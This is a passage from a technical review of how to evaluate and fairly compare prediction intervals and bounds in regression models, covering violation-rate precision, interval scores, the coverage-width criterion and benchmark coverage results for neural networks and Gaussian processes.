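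Simple test functions remain common. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) demonstrates its new method on the curve y = x³, adding noise only between x = −2 and x = 2, where the noise's standard deviation rises from 0 to 20. Because the true noise is known, the test can check the estimated noise at each input as well as the total interval width. Success on one smooth cubic is weak evidence that a method will work on more complicated functions. Failure would be more informative, since a method that cannot produce reliable intervals on a simple function is unlikely to do so on a harder problem.

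Knowing the true function also helps to find intervals that are too wide. *Effect-Wise Inference for Smoothing Spline ANOVA on Tensor-Product Sobolev Space* (2026) repeatedly simulated data for splines with several inputs and compared the length of the intervals with the actual spread of the estimates. The older Bayesian intervals became too long as the sample grew. A new type was shorter but had slightly lower coverage.

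Simulations are most convincing where scientists have a good model of the process. In what Haußmann and colleagues call multiclosure tests, particle physicists generate many data sets from a known physical model, with realistic measurement errors, and repeat the entire analysis on each. They then compare the average error with the stated uncertainty, which reveals predictions that are consistently too high or too low.

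Testing many true functions instead of one also helps, because a method then cannot succeed merely by suiting one curve. *Conformalized Physics-Informed Weak Regression for Parameter Estimation in Epidemic Models* (2026) simulates epidemics with parameters, such as infection rates, drawn from a range of 50% on either side of published values, and checks 90% simultaneous intervals on 2,000 new simulated epidemics per model. The intervals are for the parameters, not f(x), but the same design would work for functions. The measured coverage is still an average over the chosen range, and may not apply to a real epidemic whose parameters lie outside that range or that spreads in a way the equations leave out.

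## How precise is a measured violation rate?

Every violation rate in a published comparison is an estimate from a finite number of test points. Other test points would have given a somewhat different rate, and so would training the same kind of model on other data. A simple formula gives the size of the error due to the choice of test points, but the error due to the choice of training data is often larger.

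### Violations as counts

Suppose a trained model has a long-run violation rate of p, the rate it would show on an unlimited supply of new cases. If the n test cases are independent draws from the same source, the number of violations follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a true rate of 5%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points with 100 test points and 0.7 with 1,000. A measured rate of 7% on 100 points is therefore no reason to distrust a 95% interval. Large failures are much easier to detect. At a rate of 36%, like that of the Gaussian process in the cos(x) test, the standard error with 200 independent points is 3.4 percentage points, so the 3-sigma intervals are clearly too narrow.

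The usual 95% range, the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when there are few violations. In the first section's table of ten test points, one interval missed f, so the range would be 10% ± 19%, which includes negative rates. With no violations, the range would have zero width. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, prefer the *Clopper–Pearson interval* because the coverages of interest are usually close to 100%. Its upper limit is the violation rate at which the observed number of violations or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which that number or more would have the same probability. For one violation in ten, the interval runs from 0.25% to 44.5%. It is exact in the sense that its confidence never falls below 95%, but it is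 often wider than necessary.

### When there are no violations

A model with a true rate of p shows no violations on n independent points with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% limit on the rate:

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −log 0.05, which is 2.996. Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials with more than 30 participants, and warns that a trial without adverse events does not show that the treatment causes none. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

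| Test points, none violated | Upper 95% limit on the rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 0.27% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 92% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 76% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 7% |
| 1,109 | 0.27% | 5% |

The last column shows how hard it is to test a 3-sigma interval. With 200 test points, a correct interval has no violations 58% of the time, but zero violations is also compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, more than five times the nominal 0.27%. A test of this size cannot measure a rate of 0.27%, because the smallest rate above zero is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. One violation is unremarkable, but three would be good evidence that the interval is too narrow, since a correct interval produces three or more in only 1.7% of such tests.

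To show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.27%, a tester needs about 1,100 points with no violations. A correct 3-sigma interval has a rate of 0.27%, so it would average three violations in that many points and almost always fail this test. It is fairer to test whether the rate is less than twice the nominal rate. With 3,700 points, 12 or fewer violations would show this with 95% confidence, and a correct interval would pass 79% of the time.

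### One trained model or many

The binomial error treats the trained model as fixed, so it is too small for a researcher who wants to judge the method that produced the model. If the long-run rates of the models that a method might produce have an average of p and a variance of V, then

variance of the measured rate = p(1 − p)/n + V · (1 − 1/n)

More test points shrink the first term but not V, because they all share one trained model.

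For split conformal prediction, theory determines V exactly. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a beta distribution for the long-run coverage with n calibration cases and a nominal level of 1 − α. This standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1 has parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 90% intervals and 100 calibration cases, the standard deviation of the coverage is 3.0 percentage points. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues calculate that coverage is below 90% for about 46% of such calibration sets and below 86% for about 10%.

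A finite test set adds binomial error to this variation, so the number of covered test points follows a *beta-binomial* distribution. With 360 test points, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, about twice the 1.6 expected from binomial error alone. An infinite test set would reduce it only to 3.0.

Developers can allow for this variation in advance. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) uses the beta-binomial distribution to choose intervals that will reach a target coverage over the next m cases with a stated probability. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues do the same for long-run coverage. With 100 calibration cases, taking the 96th smallest error instead of the 91st makes it at least 95% likely that long-run coverage is 90% or more.

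### Fifty training sets for each method

No such formula exists for the spread of an ensemble or for dropout, so researchers have to retrain the models. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, compared six methods:

- a single network with a variance output
- Monte Carlo dropout
- a deep ensemble
- Bayes by Backprop, a form of variational inference
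- SWAG, which saves the weights repeatedly late in training, fits a Gaussian distribution to them and draws new weights from it
- split conformal prediction

The study used one synthetic data set and four real ones. For each training size from 30 to 500, it drew 50 random training sets from a pool, trained every method from scratch on each, and tested all the models on the same held-out data. The synthetic test set had 360 points.

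The binomial error for 360 test points is 1.6 percentage points at the nominal coverage of 90%. With 50 training points, the standard deviation of the measured coverage across training sets was 4.7 percentage points for dropout, three times as large, and 16.9 for SWAG, more than ten times as large. The ratio for dropout is slightly too high, because its coverage was well below 90%, where the binomial error is larger. The table therefore gives the binomial error at each method's actual coverage. The last column gives the number of independent test points for which the binomial error alone would equal the observed standard deviation.

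| Method | Average coverage | Standard deviation (points) | Binomial error (points) | Equivalent independent points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 68.9% | 4.7 | 2.4 | 97 |
| Deep ensemble | 58.3% | 4.6 | 2.6 | 115 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 56.9% | 3.9 | 2.6 | 161 |
| Split conformal | 92.8% | 5.4 | 1.4 | 23 |
| SWAG | 89.3% | 16.9 | 1.6 | 3 |

SWAG's average coverage is the closest to 90%, but it varies so much between runs that a single run measures it only about as precisely as three independent test points would. Even that overstates SWAG's reliability, because Zhan and colleagues left out the 12% of runs in which its training failed. The single network had the most repeatable coverage, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, because its intervals were so narrow that they contained almost none of the test values in any run.

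With 30 training points, average coverage was 60.1% for dropout (standard deviation 8.4) and 59.5% for the ensemble (standard deviation 5.2). If the two results varied independently, the ensemble would have higher coverage in almost half of all single-run comparisons.

These standard deviations leave out some of the uncertainty, because all 50 runs used the same test points. With 500 training points, for example, dropout's standard deviation was 1.3 percentage points, smaller than its binomial error of 1.9. If each run had used fresh test points, the standard deviation could not have been smaller than the binomial error. Zhan and colleagues analyse coverage with a beta-binomial model, which cannot represent variation this small, so it fits their design poorly at this training size.

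The larger training sets also overlapped. Any two draws of 500 from the synthetic pool of 840 share at least 160 points, and about 300 on average. For a simple average, this makes the standard deviation across draws 36% lower than it would be with fresh data, and the effect on coverage may be similar.

Each run also had its own random seed, which determines the starting weights, among other things. The reported standard deviations therefore combine the effects of the data and the seed. Separating the two requires retraining on the same data with different seeds. In a separate analysis of a neural network's scores, Zhan and colleagues found that as training data increased, the variation due to training randomness shrank much more slowly than the variation due to the data.

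### Rankings that reverse

Zhan and colleagues also show that the ranking of dropout and deep ensembles by *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) can change with the size of the training set. The CRPS, which is not a measure of coverage, is the squared difference between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step at the observed value, added up over all possible values. A lower score is better, and accurate predictions and suitable widths both lower it. The table gives the estimated probability that dropout has the better average score.

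| Data set | 30 training points | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Energy efficiency | 98% | 100% | 94% | 2% | – |
| Concrete strength | 91% | 84% | 83% | 45% | 95% |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Yacht resistance | 13% | 1% | 0% | – | – |

By CRPS, the ensemble is almost certainly better on the synthetic data with 30 training points, and dropout is with 50. On the energy data, dropout leads at first and the ensemble overtakes it at 200 points. Even at 200, however, dropout's 90% intervals contain 92% of observations and the ensemble's only 81%. Dropout's coverage is also closer to 90% at the smaller training sizes. The CRPS reversals are a reason to distrust a ranking from a single training size, but they do not show that the ranking by violation rate is equally unstable.

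Even with a probability of 100%, dropout would not score better in every experiment. With 50 training points on the synthetic data, Zhan and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that dropout would score better in a new experiment. The average difference in CRPS was 0.015, about as large as the standard deviation of either method's score.

The scores become more repeatable with more training data, but slowly. According to the trends Zhan and colleagues fitted to the synthetic results, halving the standard deviation of the CRPS takes about 5 times as much training data for dropout and 17 times as much for the single network.

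### Repeated splits of one data set

Most researchers have only one real data set. They often split it at random many times into training and test data, then average the results. Averaging reduces the influence of any one split, but the results from different splits are not independent. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) explains that the training sets are largely the same, the test sets overlap, and one split may train on a case that another uses for testing.

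Suppose a researcher tests on a random 10% of a 1,000-case data set, 50 times over, and measures a violation rate of 5%. The standard error of that rate cannot be much below 0.7 percentage points, even if retraining made no difference to the intervals, because there are only 1,000 different cases. Applying the binomial formula to all 5,000 interval checks would give 0.3 points, because the formula treats repeated checks of the same case as independent.

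*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) divides the variance of such an average into two parts. *Split noise* comes from the random choice of splits, and more splits reduce it. *Sampling variance* comes from the random draw of the data set itself, and it remains however often the researcher splits the data. A common correction, which Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003, estimates the total variance from S splits as

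s² · (1/S + test size / training size)

where s is the standard deviation of the results across splits. The ordinary formula has only the 1/S.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 splits, each with nine times as much training data as test data. Two models differ by 0.025 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.040 across splits. The ordinary standard error is 0.0057, which makes the difference appear highly significant (p = 0.000055). The corrected standard error is 0.0145, and the difference is no longer significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.091). Under the correction, the 50 splits are equivalent to fewer than eight independent ones, and even infinitely many splits would only reduce the standard error to 0.0133. The correction is approximate, but without it, a chance difference on one data set can look like strong evidence that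 one method is better.

### Is the coverage different from the nominal level?

For conformal prediction, researchers can compare the measured coverage with the exact distribution that theory predicts. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends doing this over many random splits to find programming errors. With 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 test cases and 100 splits, the average coverage of 90% intervals should have a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points, so an average of 89% would almost certainly mean a mistake.

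This check cannot detect that a model calibrated in summer will fail in winter. Shuffling makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable, so the average will be close to 90% for any data set, including one that mixes summer and winter measurements.

A fixed test set can reveal such a change. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, conformal intervals on the concrete data had an average coverage of only 59%, 31 points below the nominal level, with 500 training points, of which 100 were for calibration. Chance cannot explain a shortfall this large, because the theoretical standard deviation is about 3 points. Either the fixed test set differed systematically from the training pool or the implementation had an error. Zhan and colleagues instead present the result as evidence that the coverage of conformal prediction varies between data sets.

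Tailor and colleagues accept a method's coverage if it lies between the 1% and 99% quantiles of the theoretical distribution for the given number of training or calibration cases. A correct method would fall outside this range in 2% of tests. The range is much narrower for larger data sets. For their approximation to full conformal prediction at a nominal 90%, it runs from about 86% to 94% on the yacht data, with 277 training cases, and from 89.7% to 90.3% on the largest data set, Facebook posts, with about 73,000 training cases.

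As a result, a coverage of 87.36% passed on the yacht data and 90.47% failed on the Facebook data, although the Facebook figure is much closer to 90%. The failure is statistically clear but hardly matters in practice, since the intervals were only slightly too wide.

The approximation's intervals were probably too narrow on the yacht data set, even though its coverage of 87.36% falls within the range. The range describes the coverage from one training set, but 87.36% is an average over ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, with a standard error of 0.58 points. Exact conformal prediction would average at least 90% over random splits of the same data, and the approximation fell short of that by more than four standard errors.

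## How can bounds of different widths be compared fairly?

Even a precisely measured violation rate means little without the width of the intervals, as the example with half-widths of 1,000 showed. In *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) mention another extreme case, a model that always outputs the whole range of possible values.

A constant interval that ignores the input and runs from the smallest to the largest training value is a good baseline. If a new observation comes from the same source as the n training values, it falls outside the interval only if it is the smallest or largest of all n + 1 values, which has a probability of 2/(n + 1). With 999 training points, the expected violation rate is therefore 0.2%, below the nominal 0.27% of a 3-sigma interval. A useful bound has to be narrower than this baseline at a similar violation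 rate.

For intervals with a lower nominal level, the baseline should leave out the tails. A constant 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the data. Dewolf and colleagues suggest dividing a model's average width by the width of this interval to get a *relative width*, which is below 1 if the model has learned anything useful from the inputs. They standardised each data set, so widths are in units of its standard deviation. On data about Facebook posts, the constant interval had a width of only 0.86, so the models' narrow intervals were less impressive than they seemed. On data about pupils' achievement in Tennessee, its width was 3.24, and the models barely improved on it.

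A model can also do worse than the baseline. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) used a Gaussian process to predict the wear of a ship's gas turbine at speeds above those in the training data. The model's 95% intervals contained every test value but were on average twice as wide as the range of the data.

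### Zero violations at very different widths

In an ablation study, Ataei and colleagues removed or changed one part of K-DAREK at a time to test how much each part contributes. They trained each version ten times on 50 points from f(x) = 10 cos(x). The last row of the table adds the constant bound 0 ± 10, which they did not test. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

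| Version | Violation rate | Average half-width | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full K-DAREK, 9 knots | 0% | 10.1 | 0.24 |
| Without spectral normalization | 0% | 2,379 | 0.25 |
| Splines only, no dense block | 1.68% | 5.4 | 0.33 |
| 5 knots | 0.01% | 210 | 0.74 |
| 15 knots | 0.07% | 2.6 | 0.23 |
| Constant bound 0 ± 10 | 0% | 10 | 7.1 |

Removing spectral normalization left the violation rate at zero and hardly affected the predictions, but it made the bounds 235 times wider. Without spectral normalization, nothing limits how steep the dense block can become, and the bound grows with that steepness. The two versions would look equal if compared only by violation rate.

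The full version does not beat the constant bound either. Since 10 cos(x) always lies between −10 and 10, the bound 0 ± 10 has no violations, and it is slightly narrower on average. A developer must know the range of f to use the constant bound, but K-DAREK requires knowing how steep f can be. K-DAREK's bounds are narrower near the knots than far from them, so they may still be useful there. A developer who knows both the range and the steepness can report only the part of each K-DAREK interval that lies between −10 and 10. The resulting interval is never wider than either bound alone, and it is valid whenever both are.

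The version with 15 knots has bounds almost four times narrower than those of the full version, but 0.07% of test points fall outside them. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious a violation is, so a single ranking requires a rule for weighing violations against width.

### The interval score

The most common rule is the *interval score*, also called the Winkler score. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) writes it in a compact form, which for a nominal level of 1 − α is

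interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the truth

The score is the interval's width plus, if the true value falls outside the interval, 2/α times the distance from the true value to the nearer limit. This multiplier is 20 for a 90% interval and 40 for a 95% interval. Researchers average the scores over the test points, and lower scores are better.

The factor is 2/α so that the correct interval gets the best score on average. Suppose a developer raises the upper limit of a 95% interval by a small amount d. The width always increases by d, and the penalty falls by 40d whenever the truth lies above the interval. This improves the average score if the truth lies above the interval more than 1 time in 40, or 2.5% of the time. If the truth lies above it less often, lowering the limit improves the average score. The best upper limit is therefore the 97.5th percentile, and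 by the same argument the best lower limit is the 2.5th. A score is called *proper* if no other answer scores better on average than the correct one.

For the ten test points in the first section, the original intervals for f have an average width of 1.40 and one violation of 0.2. At the 95% level, their average score is 1.40 + 40 × 0.2/10 = 2.20. The table compares these intervals with versions 50% wider and with a constant interval from the smallest to the largest of the ten values of f.

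| Intervals | Average width | Violations | Score at 95% | Score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.40 | 1 of 10 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| Stretched by half | 2.10 | 0 of 10 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Constant, 2.1 to 4.5 | 2.40 | 0 of 10 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

If these are supposed to be 95% intervals, the stretched ones are slightly better. The original ones are clearly better as 80% intervals, because the penalty for a miss is then only 10 times its distance from the interval.

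The interval score also rewards what *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls error indication, meaning that the intervals are wide where the errors are large. In the earlier example of conformal intervals, the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for 90% of inputs and 4 for the rest. Intervals with a constant half-width of 2.9 and intervals that use the correct standard deviation for each input both have an average coverage of 95%. Their average widths are similar, at 5.8 and 5.1, but their interval scores are 10.2 and 6.1 because the constant intervals miss the difficult cases often and by a lot.

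The score does not work for a worst-case bound at the bound's nominal level, because α is then zero and a single violation makes the score infinite. To compare K-DAREK with a 3-sigma interval, a researcher could score both at the 3-sigma level, where each violation adds 741 times its distance outside the bound.

The score also favors intervals that the truth falls above and below equally often, which puts methods that look for the shortest interval at a disadvantage. Suppose y has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so small values are common and large ones rare. The interval from 0 to 3.00 has 95% coverage, and so does the interval from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile (0.03 to 3.69). The first is 18% shorter, but its average score is worse (5.00 against 4.68). No simple change to the score would solve this. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*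 (2022) cites the view that comparing intervals with a given coverage but no specified percentiles is difficult and perhaps impossible.

A good score does not guarantee good coverage. In one of the tests by Lawal and colleagues, where the test inputs were distributed somewhat differently from the training inputs, NGBoost had the best average rank. This method uses decision trees to predict a mean and a standard deviation. Its nominal 95% intervals were narrow and contained only 81% of observations. The differences in rank were small enough to be due to chance, but a safety engineer would still want to see the coverage next to the score. More generally, Dheur (2025) points out in *Distribution-Free and Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty in Probabilistic Machine Learning* that the total of a proper score is not enough to identify what is wrong with a model.

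### The coverage-width criterion

Many engineering papers instead use the *coverage-width criterion* (CWC), which Khosravi and colleagues introduced around 2010. It remains popular. Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation*, include it among their measures, and *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) uses it as the main one. Its usual form is:

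- CWC = W if coverage is at or above the target
- CWC = W × (1 + exp(η × (target − coverage))) if coverage is below the target

W is the average width, often divided by the range of the data, and lower values are better. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) explains that the criterion was meant to correct the main weakness of coverage, which is that it does not account for width. The researcher chooses η, which controls how severely the criterion penalises low coverage.

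With a target of 95% and η = 50, the value used in *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining*, the penalty multiplies the width as follows:

| Coverage | Factor |
|---|---|
| 95% or more | 1 |
| 94.9% | 2.05 |
| 94% | 2.65 |
| 90% | 13.2 |

The jump in CWC just below the target coverage makes it very sensitive to chance. On 1,000 test points, a model with 50 violations exactly meets a 95% coverage target, and one more violation doubles its CWC. A perfectly calibrated model would have 51 or more violations in about 46% of such tests.

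The choice of η can also change which method scores better. Suppose method A has 95% coverage and a width of 10, while method B has 90% coverage and a width of 3. With η = 50, their scores are 10 and 39.5, so A is better. With η = 10, they are 10 and 7.9, so B is better.

A more serious objection is that developers can game the criterion. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, prove that it is not proper with an example in which all values lie between 0 and 1, mostly near the ends. The correct 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, so its CWC is its width, 0.966. Suppose a forecaster instead chooses at random, giving the whole range from 0 to 1 in 90% of cases and the single point 0.5 in the other 10%. Coverage is still 90%, but the average width is only 0.9, so the CWC is better than that of the correct interval.

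The interval score, where lower is better, averages 0.98 for the correct interval and 1.65 for the random answers, because the single point is usually far from the truth and each miss adds 20 times its distance to the score. An even simpler way to get a good CWC is to give intervals of zero width. The CWC multiplies everything by the width, so these intervals get a perfect score of 0 even if they never contain the truth.

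The criterion may also favour particular methods. Barry-Straume and colleagues compare five approaches, including Lower-Upper Bound Estimation, in which a neural network outputs the two limits of the interval directly. The original version of this method trains the network to minimise a formula almost identical to the CWC, so it has an advantage when methods are compared by the CWC.

### Scores for the whole distribution

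The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) from the previous section has no nominal level, because it is computed from the whole predicted distribution. Like the interval score, it is proper, but it is much less sensitive to intervals that are too narrow.

Suppose the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, but a model predicts a standard deviation of 0.5. Its nominal 95% intervals contain only 67% of observations. Its average interval score is 90% worse than that of a model with the correct standard deviation (8.9 against 4.7), but its CRPS is only 8% worse (0.61 against 0.56). Slightly more accurate predictions could therefore give the overconfident model the better CRPS despite its poor intervals. This makes the CRPS a reasonable choice for users who care about typical cases but a poor one for those who care about violations.

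CRPS also requires a full distribution, which some methods do not provide. Zhan and colleagues had to fit a Gaussian to each split conformal interval to include that method in their CRPS comparison, and they advise readers to treat the result as an approximation. In their comparison, CRPS and the interval score ranked the methods differently even at the largest training size, 500 points.

### Comparison at equal coverage

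Another approach is to give all the models the same coverage and then compare widths. For symmetric intervals, the researcher can do this in three steps:

1. Run each model on held-out data and divide each error by the half-width of its interval.
2. Sort these ratios and pick the one with the rank used in split conformal prediction.
3. Multiply all of the model's half-widths by this ratio.

This can change the impression that violation rates give. In the test on cos(x) described in the first section, the Gaussian process had an average half-width of 0.02 and missed the function at 36% of test points, while K-DAREK had an average half-width of 2.07 and no violations. If the Gaussian process's errors are Gaussian and it underestimates them by the same factor everywhere, making its intervals 3.3 times wider would reduce the violation rate to 0.27%, with an average half-width of about 0.07. Real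 errors are less regular, so the necessary factor may be larger, but even intervals ten times wider would have an average half-width of only 0.2. K-DAREK's bounds were on average about twice as wide as the constant bound 0 ± 1, which always contains cos(x).

The correction needs enough held-out data, at least 370 cases for 3-sigma intervals. For function intervals, the researcher usually has to simulate these data.

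*Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) is an example with real measurements. It averaged results over 50 random seeds for several kinds of 90% intervals, including these:

| Method | Coverage | Average width (megapascals) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 76.5% | 156.6 |
| Quantile regression, conformalized | 92.0% | 200.3 |
| Gaussian process | 88.7% | 72.8 |

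Quantile regression predicts the limits of the interval directly. To conformalize it, the researchers moved both limits outwards by the same amount, about 22 megapascals on average. The Gaussian process's coverage was slightly below 90%. Assuming Gaussian errors, raising it to 92% would take only a 10% increase in width, to about 80 megapascals. At equal coverage, its intervals would be less than half as wide as those of quantile regression.

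Comparing only the corrected intervals hides how well calibrated the models were before correction. Uncorrected quantile regression intervals missed the true value more than twice as often as they should have. Miscalibration can be much worse for neural networks. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* that many ways of training networks with a variance output perform well once the developer recalibrates the variances on held-out data. Without recalibration, the variances shrank almost to zero and the uncertainty estimates were extremely poor. A user without spare data for calibration would have to use the uncorrected intervals.

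To measure the effect of setting data aside for calibration, Dewolf and colleagues tested most models in three versions: trained on all the data, trained on half, and trained on half with the other half used for conformal calibration. When a model was already well calibrated, training on all the data tended to give narrower intervals than conformalizing it. Using a quarter of the data for calibration instead of half made the intervals 7% narrower on average without noticeably changing coverage. Calibrating on the training data made coverage fall sharply for some models, because errors are smaller on training data than on new data.

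A comparison at equal coverage would also favor the random forecaster in Pinson and Tastu's example, since both kinds of interval have 90% coverage and the random ones are narrower on average. A comparison of widths should therefore include the interval score.

### A fair protocol

Several recent benchmarks test all their methods under one protocol, and their experience suggests the following steps:

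1. Decide whether the intervals should contain f(x) or y, and count violations against the same quantity for every model.
2. Choose one nominal level for all the probabilistic methods, and identify worst-case bounds as a separate kind in the results.
3. Treat noise in the same way for every model. If the target is y, every interval must include the noise variance, and if the target is f(x), none should.
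4. Spend the same effort on tuning each method. Lawal and colleagues tried eight random settings for most of their methods and selected the one with the best interval score on part of the training data. When the test data resembled the training data, tuning improved the typical score by 14% for quantile regression with boosted trees but by only 3% for a Bayesian neural network. A researcher who tunes a new method and leaves its competitors at their default settings can easily create a difference of that size.
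5. Use the same training, calibration and test data for every method, and keep related measurements together. Lawal and colleagues had many measurements from each of a number of jet engines. When they calibrated split conformal prediction on whole engines, its 95% intervals contained 96% of measurements from new engines. When they instead drew individual measurements at random, so that the same engines appeared in both training and calibration data, coverage fell to 90% and the intervals became 24% narrower. The worse procedure would have looked better in a comparison of widths alone.
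6. Test several nominal levels, because a model can be right at one and wrong at another. Suppose the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian. Gaussian intervals with the correct coverage at 95% then have a coverage of 65% at a nominal 50%. Lawal and colleagues tested only 95% intervals, so their results may not apply at other levels.
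7. Report the average width as well as the violation rate, state whether it is the full or half width, and compare it with a constant interval. Some conformal methods return infinite intervals when they have too little relevant data. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* leaves these out of the interval score and reports how common they are separately.
8. Repeat the whole experiment with new training sets and report how much the results vary.

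A fair comparison also needs enough data sets to detect differences between methods. In the tests by Lawal and colleagues where training and test data came from the same source, the average coverage of 95% intervals ranged from 81% to 96% across methods, but the methods' rankings by interval score did not differ significantly (p = 0.23). With only seven data sets, the significance test could have detected only large and consistent differences.

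### A model results table

The table below shows what the results of such a comparison could look like for three invented models and a constant interval. All intervals are for y, which has an overall standard deviation of 3, and all errors are Gaussian. Models A and C are equally accurate, with an error standard deviation of 1, but A predicts a standard deviation of 0.5 and C predicts 2. Model B is less accurate, with an error standard deviation of 1.5, which it predicts correctly. Widths and scores are for 95% intervals, and the ranges in brackets come from 20 imaginary training sets.

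| Model | Coverage at 80% | Coverage at 95% | Average width | Relative width | Interval score | Width at equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48% | 67% (62–72%) | 2.0 | 0.17 | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| B | 80% | 95% (93–97%) | 5.9 | 0.50 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| C | 99% | 99.99% (99.9–100%) | 7.8 | 0.67 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| Constant interval | 80% | 95% (94–96%) | 11.8 | 1.00 | 14.0 | 11.8 |

C would rank first by violation rate even though its intervals are twice as wide as they need to be, and A would rank first by width even though a third of the observations fall outside its intervals. The coverage columns show both problems, and the ranges show that they are too large to be due to chance in one training set. However, the constant interval is as well calibrated as B, so a fair comparison requires relative width as well as coverage.

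The last two columns are for different users. B is the best choice for someone who has to use the intervals as delivered, because it has the best interval score. A and C are better for someone with enough held-out data to correct the widths, because their predictions are more accurate and their corrected intervals are a third narrower than B's. If A and C differ in memory use or prediction time, that difference can decide between them.

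## Which models' bounds failed most often on benchmark data?

In most published comparisons on real data, bounds from ensembles and dropout networks failed far more often than those from Gaussian processes. Much of that gap arises because researchers often built the intervals from only the spread of the predictions, which describes uncertainty about f(x), and then counted violations against noisy observations. When the intervals included a noise term, the same kinds of network came close to their nominal coverage.

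Most of the data sets come from a public collection at the University of California, Irvine, and cover subjects such as concrete strength, power plant output and wine quality. The true function is unknown for all of them, so the violation rates below are the share of measured y values that fall outside the predicted bounds.

### Intervals built from spread alone

*Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) compared seven methods on nine of these data sets. All the intervals had a nominal level of 95%, and the results are averages over 20 train/test splits. The table gives full interval widths in standard deviations of y.

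| Method | Average coverage | Range over the nine data sets | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 96.0% | 88.6–99.9% | 1.86 |
| Variational inference | 95.9% | 90.6–98.1% | 1.55 |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 95.6% | 86.5–99.4% | 1.29 |
| Linear regression | 94.3% | 89.6–96.5% | 2.23 |
| Ensemble of 40 networks | 62.7% | 39.2–91.6% | 0.50 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 60.2% | 35.7–92.1% | 0.81 |
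| Monte Carlo dropout, last layer only | 17.9% | 9.3–26.8% | 0.19 |

The ensemble consisted of 40 ordinary networks, none of which predicted the noise. Its interval ran from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of their predictions. For dropout, Kompa and colleagues used the same percentiles of the predictions from 200 random passes.

On the Power Plant data, where the task is to predict a plant's electrical output from four environmental measurements, the ensemble's intervals had an average width of 0.25 and contained 40% of the observations. The Gaussian process's intervals had a width of 0.98 and contained 96%. If the errors are Gaussian and the widths roughly constant, both results imply a typical prediction error of about 0.24, so the ensemble's predictions were about as accurate as the Gaussian process's, and intervals four times as wide would have given it about the same coverage.

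The width of the ensemble's interval corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.064 between members, which accounts for about 7% of the variance of its errors. The other 93% is noise, plus any error that the members share. With 40 members, a nominal 95% percentile interval contains a new draw from the same distribution only about 90% of the time, which explains just 5 points of the 55-point shortfall in coverage.

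The results across data sets also suggest that the ensemble's bounds were too narrow because they left out noise. Its coverage was best on the yacht and energy data (92% and 87%), where its typical error was only about 0.1 standard deviations, so there was little noise to leave out. Coverage was about 40% on the wine and protein data, where the typical error was 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations.

Kompa and colleagues' Gaussian-process intervals almost certainly include noise, because thousands of training points should leave much less uncertainty about f than a width of 0.98 implies. The paper calls them credible intervals, though, a term that often refers to intervals for f alone. The linear-regression intervals are similarly ambiguous, because the printed formula has no noise term and would give a width below 0.1 on the Power Plant data, but the reported width is 1.05.

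Kompa and colleagues attribute the poor coverage of ensembles and dropout to overconfident intervals. This is true of the intervals they built, but we can infer little from it about neural networks in general. Networks that treat only their last layer as random had some of the best coverage and all of the worst. Their coverage was at least 86% on every data set with variational inference, but always below 27% with dropout.

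### The same network with and without noise

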